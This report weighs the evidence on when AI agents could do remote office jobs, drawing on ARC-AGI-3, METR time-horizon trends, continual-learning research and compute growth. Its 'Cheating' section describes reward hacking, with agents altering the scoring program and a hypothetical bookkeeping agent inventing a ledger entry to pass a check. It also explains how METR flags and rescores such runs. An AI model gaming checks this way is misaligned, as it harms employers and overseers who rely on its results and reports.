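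### Learning an unfamiliar game

The best-known test of how quickly an AI system learns something new is the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each of its environments is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and gets no instructions. The model's prompt says little more than that it is playing a game and should win. The model has to work out what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to win, and later levels build on what it learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols so that prior knowledge would help as little as possible, and aimed for games that a person can finish in about 20 minutes.

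Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them finished. ARC Prize states on this basis that humans can solve 100% of the environments, though any one person might not solve them all.

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap for agents that beat the baseline. An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. An agent that finishes every level but takes three times as many actions as the baseline scores about 11%, so a low score can result from slow learning or from failure to finish levels.

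When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the same day that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (or scaffold) and 99.9% with a second one, the Provider Adapter.

The harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier work they keep. OpenAI had looked into this in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly, and described the cause in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI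 kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

The Provider Adapter makes the same two changes for Astra, and they affected its score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, well above its best result on the standard harness at maximum effort. Limits on memory and tools had also held back an older model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the standard harness and cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

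This partly supports Patel's argument, because a model that keeps losing track of its earlier reasoning learns badly. But better record-keeping fixed the problem without changing the weights, at least over the length of a game, which counts against his claim that notes and summaries cannot support real learning.

Part of the rise since March may reflect training on similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the tests' number code for colours although the prompt never mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which limits the problem but cannot rule it out.

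Neither the 62.7% score nor the 99.9% score is much evidence of how an agent would do over months in a job. Six months of full-time work is about 3,000 times as long as a 20-minute game. The games have fixed rules and goals, and nothing moves until the player acts. Finishing a level clearly shows success, but a bookkeeper who mistakenly records the boiler as a repair may not find out until the accountant looks at the books a year later. The designers also made each game different from the others, so an agent has little chance to show that playing nine games helps it with the tenth, which is the kind of improvement Patel is talking about. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

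### Further training on the firm's own work

A provider could also help a model retain what it learns from experience by updating its weights. Patel considered the usual method, reinforcement learning, too clumsy for this. It strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so somebody has to build a practice environment with a score for each part of the job. His human editors improved by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, without practice environments or scores.

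Greenblatt replied that people may learn in much the same way, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He thought AI systems judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but that they were improving at both. He also suspected that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would already solve Patel's podcast problems if somebody offered it as an easy feature.

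Companies have started to sell something like on-the-job learning. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, an 18-person start-up whose platform gathers feedback on a model's work inside a client's applications and uses it to retrain an open model. Harvey and Rogo use it to teach their systems the details of contract analysis and company valuation. Both sell AI tools to whole professions, so this resembles training a specialist more than learning one small firm's habits. Our bookkeeper's firm might produce a few dozen corrections a month, and a method that learns little from each example would not improve much from so few.

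Retraining can also damage what a model already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a possible remedy in October 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. Their model collects new information during use and processes it in an offline phase they call sleep. In this phase, the model moves the new material into fresh parameters instead of overwriting old ones, then rehearses on examples it has generated.

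Behrouz and Mirrokni tested this by having a model learn to translate into one unfamiliar language after another. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model forgot the earlier languages, while the sleeping model's performance on them hardly dropped. This directly measures learning across successive tasks, and the result is encouraging. A job is harder because some of what the agent learned in January will be wrong by June, and it has to replace that and keep the rest.

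In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues reported that an open model had edited its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model received its weights, some graded practice problems in mathematics and up to 20 chances to test an edit. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of the eight sessions, the model withdrew its edit. Each session started from the original weights, so gains did not carry over between sessions. The Rio Times found no independent replication.

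### Whether broad training is enough

Amodei doubts that job-specific learning matters as much as Patel believes. GPT-1, an early language model, was trained on a narrow range of fiction and did poorly on other text. Its successor was trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to generalize. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, in effect performing a linear regression, which nobody had taught it to do. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way if developers train on a wide enough range of tasks. He thinks that broad training and learning in context may together be enough for his "country of geniuses", though he acknowledges that there may be gaps.

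In a December 2025 essay, which a forum reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel notes that developers pay for environments in which models practice using Excel or a web browser. He argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

I don't think the dilemma works. Even if an agent could learn Excel at work, teaching the model once before release would be more efficient than having thousands of copies learn it separately. But Patel is right that training before release has limits, since an agent can't learn from it that half of one owner's phone bill is personal. Broad training can help an agent adapt to a job faster, but the agent still has to get the facts about a particular firm from another source.

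Patel and Amodei are also closer on dates than their argument suggests. Patel asked when he would be as happy with an AI editor as with a human one after six months of working with each. Amodei guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds. In his 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032. His estimate for an AI that could do a small firm's taxes from start to finish was 2028. In December 2025 he wrote on the site of his Dwarkesh Podcast that laboratories would probably release an early form of continual learning in 2026, and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. So even if Patel is right, his argument only delays the remote worker to the early or middle 2030s.

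In November 2026, Patel hosted a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and the more cautious forecaster Ege Erdil. Patel (2026) says in his introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on much more than he had expected. Their main dispute was whether AI will surpass every human expert before 2029.

### Karpathy, Sutton and LeCun

Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was "still a decade away" and that the problems were tractable but difficult. He thinks long engineering work will produce working agents, so he disputes the schedule but not the method. The speed at which agents improve will test his view.

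A year later, in an October 2026 post reported in Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, Karpathy wrote that a small group with access to internal systems could finish years of work in weeks, while most professionals "still see only a modest uplift". His numbers are rough guesses. According to IlSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte*, he finds the benefits clearest where the work has explicit goals, suitable tools and results that someone can check. Bookkeeping only partly meets these conditions, because matching the bank statement has a checkable result but deciding what the owner meant by "boiler repair" does not.

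Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds that an intelligent system must learn continually from its own experience and that a separate training phase makes no sense. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about the company they founded to build such systems, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned needs constant correction.

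That is a good reason to expect trouble from an agent that stops learning when it starts the job. It doesn't show that the correction has to happen in the weights, because an agent can correct its notes instead. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". If he is right, one of the main obstacles to retraining a model on the job could be removed.

Patel made a related argument to Amodei, that a system with a real capacity to learn would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and practice environments to master office software. Amodei agreed it is puzzling that models train on trillions of words while people manage with far fewer. He guessed that this difference does not matter, because training also has to do some of what evolution did for the human brain.

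ARC-AGI-3 gives some support to both sides. On the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so once trained it could learn a new game from very little experience. But Astra cost over $300 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that text contains too little information about how the world behaves, and that a system needs a learned model of the world to predict what its actions will do. In September 2026 he was still saying that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to the magazine Alliancy.

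Astra's performance in games is some evidence against the broadest version of this claim. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules, tracked objects and positions in its own shorthand, and used both to plan its moves. This is a kind of world model, although the game worlds were tiny and entirely predictable. LeCun may still be right about the physical world, but a bookkeeper works mostly with text and numbers, so his objection applies much less to an AI remote worker than to human-level intelligence in general.

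## What measured trends imply if they continue

The dates that Amodei, Patel and Karpathy attached to their views on what agents lack were guesses. Another way to forecast when AI remote workers will arrive is to measure what agents can do, plot the results over time and extend the line. The best-known chart of this kind comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

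### How METR measures a time horizon

The method starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. For most tasks, METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the completion times of the people who succeed. An agent then attempts every task six times.

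Agents usually pass the short tasks and fail the long ones. To find where success turns to failure, METR fits a logistic regression that predicts success from the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The fitted chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The number β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, which is always shorter, is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread that tracks METR's releases.

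A horizon describes how hard tasks are by how long they take a person, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster. The agent's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

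### The series so far

The table's values for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which re-estimated 14 models in January 2026 on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The values for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview from Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. The value for GPT-6 Astra is third-hand, since Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, took it from The Information's account of METR's November update.

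| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to chart) | about 16 hours | – |
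| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week | – |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR was running out of tasks that the best agents could not do, and it needs some failures to place an agent's horizon. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those and estimated the times for the rest. David Rein of METR stressed that the result for Opus 4.6 was "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

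*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The update added tasks that should take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This should make a measured time horizon of a work week more meaningful than it would have been in May, although METR still estimates how long many of its longest tasks take.

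Forecasters quote several doubling times for this series, and most of the difference comes from where they start the line.

- **About seven months.** *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the method, found this for models released since 2019. The January estimate was almost the same, at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.
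- **About four months.** Using only models released since 2023, METR got 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161.
- **89 days.** This is the January estimate for models released since 2024. It rests on the fewest models, and METR published no interval for it. On the older task set, the same period gave 109 days.

Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from the November update. A quick check against the table gives the same rate, since the horizon grew from 40 minutes to about 40 hours in 21 months, a factor of 60, or 5.9 doublings.

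AI capabilities already appear to be ahead of the slow trend. A METR researcher writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 pace implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. If the reported value for Astra is even roughly right, a model passed that mark by September.

### Extending the line

An employer needs work that succeeds more than half the time, so the 80% horizon is a better starting point than the 50% horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it was about 3.1 hours. It would have to double about 5.75 times to reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) and about 9.3 times to reach a work-year (2,000 hours).

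| Doubling time | 80% horizon reaches a work-month | 80% horizon reaches a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17 months (October 2027) | 27 months (August 2028) |
| 4 months | 23 months (April 2028) | 37 months (June 2029) |
| 7 months | 40 months (September 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) |

These dates are calculated from the trend and are not a forecast. They depend little on the starting value. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours, and starting from there would bring each date forward by only one to three months. The doubling time matters much more, but even with the longest one, the horizon reaches a work-year in 2031. This is therefore a serious argument for the remote-worker forecast, provided that the trend continues and measures what a remote worker does.

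A horizon of 167 hours also isn't equivalent to a month in a job. METR counts something as one long task only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks. By this rule, a month of bookkeeping is mostly short tasks, such as matching one payment to one invoice, and an agent with a horizon of a few hours might handle nearly all of them. The work that connects one week to another is harder to place on the scale. Remembering in the fourth week what the owner said in the first takes a bookkeeper no time, so it adds nothing to the length of a task, but an agent can fail at it.

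The dates in the table could be too late for a job made of many small tasks if the agent is very reliable at each one. Whether they are depends on how fast success falls as the required reliability rises.

### From half the time to nearly always

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model that fills the gap. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, however far it has got. Success then decays the way a radioactive sample does, with the 50% horizon *h* as its half-life:

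*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

After one half-life the agent has a 50% chance of still being on track, and after two it has a 25% chance. This is the same calculation as for the 200 bookkeeping entries with a 99% success rate each, with minutes in place of entries. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at success rate *p* as *h* × log₂(1/*p*). If *h* is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is 0.32 × 16 hours, or about 5 hours, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 × 16 hours, or about 14 minutes.

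The 99% figure should worry employers most. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a programmer two days would reach 99% reliability, the kind people expect of a payroll run, only on tasks that take a programmer about 15 minutes.

The model also predicts that the 80% horizon should always be 32% of the 50% horizon, which METR's data can test. This table uses METR's original values for Opus 4.5, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

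| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, Ord's model | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 5 h | about 3.1 h |

The measured value is lower every time, so agents fail short tasks more often than a constant rate of mistakes would predict. If we draw METR's curve through the two values for Mythos Preview, the model's 99% horizon is about 4 minutes instead of 14. On long tasks, METR's curve predicts more success than Ord's model does. It gives Mythos Preview about a 12% chance of completing a 167-hour task, compared with less than 0.1% under Ord's model. Nobody has tested Mythos Preview on enough tasks of that length to say which estimate is closer.

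GPT-5's results suggest why a constant rate fits badly. If it had an even chance of passing each attempt at every task near its horizon, it would pass all six attempts on only one task in 64. In fact it passed every attempt on about a third of such tasks and failed every attempt on another third. So whether it failed depended mostly on the kind of task and much less on chance. This is fairly good news for employers, because predictable failures are easier to supervise than random ones. If an agent always gets foreign-currency invoices wrong but always matches bank transactions correctly, the employer can withhold those invoices from it.

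### Whether a longer task is a harder one

The horizon scale is based on the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for an agent as they get longer for a person. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by estimating from the data how human time converts into difficulty for an AI. The result was close to METR's straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, meaning a 30-minute task was barely harder for the systems than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

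This weakens the case for the 89-day doubling time. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4o, from 2024, at 5 or 6 minutes, so a trend line that starts with models of its generation includes several easy doublings at the beginning. That doesn't fully explain the faster pace, because o1, at 40 minutes, was already past the flat stretch, and the horizon has doubled about every 3.6 months since.

Other evidence suggests that a task's length is only one of the things that make it hard. On the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects, success does not fall as projects get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents given work by the company's researchers succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of jobs writing code to run and serve models. The type of job is probably a better guide to whether an agent will succeed than the hours the job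 takes.

### Whether software tasks stand for remote work

METR's tasks are mostly programming, but the forecast covers nearly everything people do on a computer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to other areas, including computer use and self-driving, with rougher data. It found similar exponential trends with very different starting points, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

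Suppose the horizon for some office task is a hundredth of the software horizon and grows at the same rate. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, which take 27 months at the four-month pace and 47 months at the seven-month pace. The date when the horizon reaches one work-month then moves from April 2028 to the middle of 2030 at the faster pace, or from September 2029 to the middle of 2033 at the slower one. A very large gap in ability would therefore delay the forecast by a few years if the growth rates are the same. The equal growth rate is the weakest part of the assumption, because developers can train models most easily on tasks that a program can score.

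Another source of bias is that the people METR times are skilled but new to the task. Someone who already knows the code would often finish much sooner, and Naam cites estimates that the difference can be as much as tenfold. A ten-hour task on METR's scale might therefore replace only one hour of an experienced employee's time. Correcting for a tenfold difference requires 3.3 more doublings, which adds 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower one.

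In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He objects that the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative sample of people and that the tasks are artificial. He draws on METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work: a program does the scoring, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. The bookkeeper's job differs from the benchmark tasks on nearly all of these points. For example, a payment to a fraudster can't be recovered.

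METR has found that some of these differences matter. Agents did worse on messier tasks in its first paper, and in later work they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Witkin is right that a horizon measured on clean tasks doesn't carry over to office work. But "almost nothing" is too strong, because a test can overstate ability at every date and still show how fast ability is growing.

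#### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Forecasters most need to know how fast AI is improving at real work, and OpenAI has published some data on this. From March to October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Those four percentages are enough to fit a rough version of METR's curve. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. The horizon is still far below a work week, but it doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, but this result is shaky because it extends the curve far below the shortest task in the data.

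Naam reaches a similar conclusion about the 80% level. After adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he gets an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. His figure for Google is about 9 minutes. He estimates that extrapolating METR's trend overstates the 80% horizon by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google, and he says the gap is growing. On this evidence, agents are quickly getting better at finishing long jobs some of the time but only slowly becoming more dependable. This helps firms that can check the output with little effort, but firms that want to stop checking have to wait for agents to become more dependable.

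This evidence has weaknesses too. It covers only seven months and comes from AI companies measuring work done with their own models. Researchers may also have handed over harder jobs as the agents improved, which would hide part of the gain.

METR's November update looked at tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models still improved at evaluation design. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Ratings like these can't be used to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

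### Cheating

An agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the task, for instance by changing the program that scores it. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for it with language models and keywords, has several people review the runs it flags, and rescores them where necessary. In January it also removed or changed tasks that were easy to game.

How to treat a flagged run is partly a matter of judgement. Counting it as a failure shortens the horizon, though the agent might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success lengthens the horizon and rewards the cheating. Dropping it leaves fewer tasks, and those lost are often the long ones METR needs most. The choice barely changes the result when cheating is rare, but it can move the horizon by more than the difference between two generations of models when a model cheats often.

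An employer would count every such run as a failure. For example, a bookkeeping agent that invents an entry to make the ledger match the bank's records passes the automatic check but does harm.

### Whether the curve stays exponential

METR's first paper fitted an exponential, a straight line and a hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential, to data from models released up to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than the other two. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so past data can't show when growth would slow.

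*AI 2027* used a faster-than-exponential curve. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's thread read it as predicting an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of the year, and took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against it. METR measured Opus 4.5 at 27 minutes that December, so the curve was too fast. But by May 2026 Mythos Preview was at 3 or 4 hours, so the prediction was off by only about five months. Part of that jump may come from METR's change of task set, and the intervals are wide enough to fit either a steady exponential or a somewhat faster curve.

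The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* argued that the fast pace since 2024 would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no sign of this so far. If the doubling time instead rose from four months to seven at the end of 2026, an 80% horizon of a work-month would arrive in early 2029 rather than April 2028.

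### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single group's software tasks are a narrow basis for a forecast, so many people also look at the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, so people can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

Epoch estimates that the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam notes that among the models METR measured, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponded to about five index points. At that rate, 14 points a year implies a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points implies one every 3.7 months. Both are close to METR's recent figures, so the fast pace is less likely to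 be an accident of METR's choice of tasks. The two measures aren't fully independent, though, because both rely on tasks with checkable answers.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company and reported in November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveats that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

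People have used these scores to estimate horizons that nobody has measured. Naam describes a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The conversion from scores to hours extends a pattern found in older models on METR's tasks to newer models and longer tasks.

Inferring job performance from the index is harder still, because a point on the index has no meaning outside the benchmarks behind it, so no score marks the level at which software can keep a firm's books. Like the psychometric AGI score, the index can also hide a weakness. A model can gain ten points by improving at mathematics and science without getting better at noticing that half of a phone bill is private. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks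 from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest index scores.

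## Whether the causes of progress will last into the 2030s

Test scores have kept rising because developers have used far more computing power and hired more researchers each year to improve their models. Neither can grow at that pace forever. The dates calculated from METR's trend therefore assume that this growth lasts until agents can do remote jobs.

### Effective compute

Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay makes the best-known argument from these inputs. It measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100 and half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten.

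He applies this unit to effective compute, which combines two kinds of growth. Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how far each calculation goes, so doubling it is worth as much as doubling the compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

In 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (first published in March 2025 as *The case for AGI by 2030* and updated in October 2026), Benjamin Todd estimates that training compute for leading models has grown about fourfold a year and efficiency about threefold. Together, these increase effective compute about 12-fold a year, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude. At that rate, effective compute would grow about 250,000-fold (12^5) in five years.

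Todd calculates that by about 2028, five years after GPT-4, a developer could train a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute. That is about the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of that size by the end of 2027 and thought it could well reach AGI.

Aschenbrenner and Todd both add improvements that effective compute leaves out. Aschenbrenner calls these "unhobbling" and reports that further training, tools and better scaffolds raised GPT-4's success rate on METR's agent tasks from 5% to nearly 40% with the same base model. Todd lists three such improvements: reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, longer thinking time and better scaffolds.

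Todd is referring to reinforcement learning that rewards models for correct answers to problems that software can check, such as maths puzzles. Developers can also use the correct solutions as training data for the next model, which can then solve harder problems. This has worked faster than Todd expected. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

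### What the extra compute buys

The calculation does not show how much effective compute a model needs to do a bookkeeper's job. For that, Aschenbrenner relied on his comparison of models to schoolchildren. Kannegieter (2024) rejected the comparison in *AI Timelines and National Security*, written for Lawfare, a site on law and security. He pointed out that a high-school student can do jobs GPT-4 could not, and won't invent court cases for a legal brief.

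Some of Kannegieter's other objections are less convincing now. He wrote that language models can't reason, citing a best score of 43% on the ARC puzzles, where people average 84%. That claim is hard to reconcile with Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series. His warning about made-up facts held up better, at least through 2025, when GPT-5 scored zero for avoiding them on the psychometric AGI test.

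Aschenbrenner hoped developers would find an equivalent of AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. Kannegieter's best objection is that a game of Go always ends in a win or a loss, while most work has no such score to train on. Even bookkeeping has one only for parts of the job, such as matching payments.

Todd thinks the strongest case against his own view is a version of this argument, in which AI becomes superhuman at clearly defined tasks but stays poor at vague work that depends on a lot of context and takes months. He replies that judging an answer is often easier than producing one, so AI models can grade each other's work even where no program can check it. He also cites signs that reasoning skills carry over, such as OpenAI's o1 improving at legal reasoning without apparent training on it. He accepts that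 such training takes longer and needs more compute. If he is right, extra compute helps with office work too, but each tenfold increase helps less there than in mathematics.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Todd estimates that training compute has grown about 4.2 times a year, mostly because spending has risen about 2.5 times a year. Chips have also become 1.3 times faster each year, and their better adaptation to AI work has added another factor of 1.3. The computing for GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million. Todd estimates that a 2028 run with about a thousand times as much compute would cost $6 billion, and that the data centre for it would cost about $60 billion.

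The total computing power available for AI has roughly tripled each year. Training compute has grown faster because developers have given training a larger share of the total, and that share cannot keep growing indefinitely.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure, and estimates of its yearly improvement range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold. Aschenbrenner and Todd both use roughly 3-fold. Aschenbrenner relied on studies of image recognition and language models that compared the training compute needed by models from different years to reach the same performance. He warned that the figure for language models was uncertain because leading developers had stopped publishing their improvements.

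Much higher figures often describe how fast the cost of using a model is falling. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Aschenbrenner calculated that the cost of getting about half of a set of competition maths problems right had fallen nearly 1,000-fold in under two years, or roughly 30-fold a year. Developers can achieve part of this fall by training a small model on a large model's answers, which Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes as common practice. This makes existing abilities cheaper but does little to create new ones. The lower figures are therefore a better guide to when an agent will first be able to do a job, and the higher figures are a better guide to how quickly the agent's price will then fall.

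If efficiency really grew 60-fold a year, past progress also took more effective compute than we thought, and each order of magnitude produced less improvement, so AGI would not necessarily be closer. The rate matters more for how much a chip shortage would slow progress. Extra training compute accounts for 56% of the growth in effective compute, counted in orders of magnitude, if efficiency grows 3-fold a year, but only 25% if it grows 60-fold. A shortage would therefore slow progress less at the higher rate, though it would still slow work on algorithms, because researchers need chips to test new ones.

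Progress could slow before it reaches any physical limit. Toby Ord, whose model of agents' mistakes appeared above, expects slower progress from 2027. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning can't keep taking a larger share of developers' compute. By Todd's account, its share of training compute went from a tiny fraction in 2024 to more than half by October 2026. If the share went from 1% to 50% in two years while total training compute grew 16-fold, the compute for reinforcement learning would have grown 800-fold. If the total grew 16-fold again over the next two years, the compute for reinforcement learning could grow at most 32-fold, because its share could only double.

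### The limits and when they bind

A deliberate slowdown, such as OpenAI's pauses in training in 2026, could end the present growth, and so could several shortages. The estimates in this table come from 80,000 Hours, except the one for public text, which Kannegieter cites.

| Limit | When it may slow growth | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories | After about one more doubling | AI chips already use about half of the most advanced capacity |
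| Chipmaking machines | From about 2029 | The only supplier may be able to support just 20% more chip output a year |
| Electricity | Between 2028 and 2030 | AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity in 2028, and 40% after another tenfold increase |
| Money | After 2028 | Another 100-fold increase in training compute would cost trillions of dollars |
| High-quality public text | About 2028 (median estimate) | Leading models already train on much of the internet |
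| Researchers | Early 2030s | Each discovery makes the next one harder, so the workforce has to keep growing |

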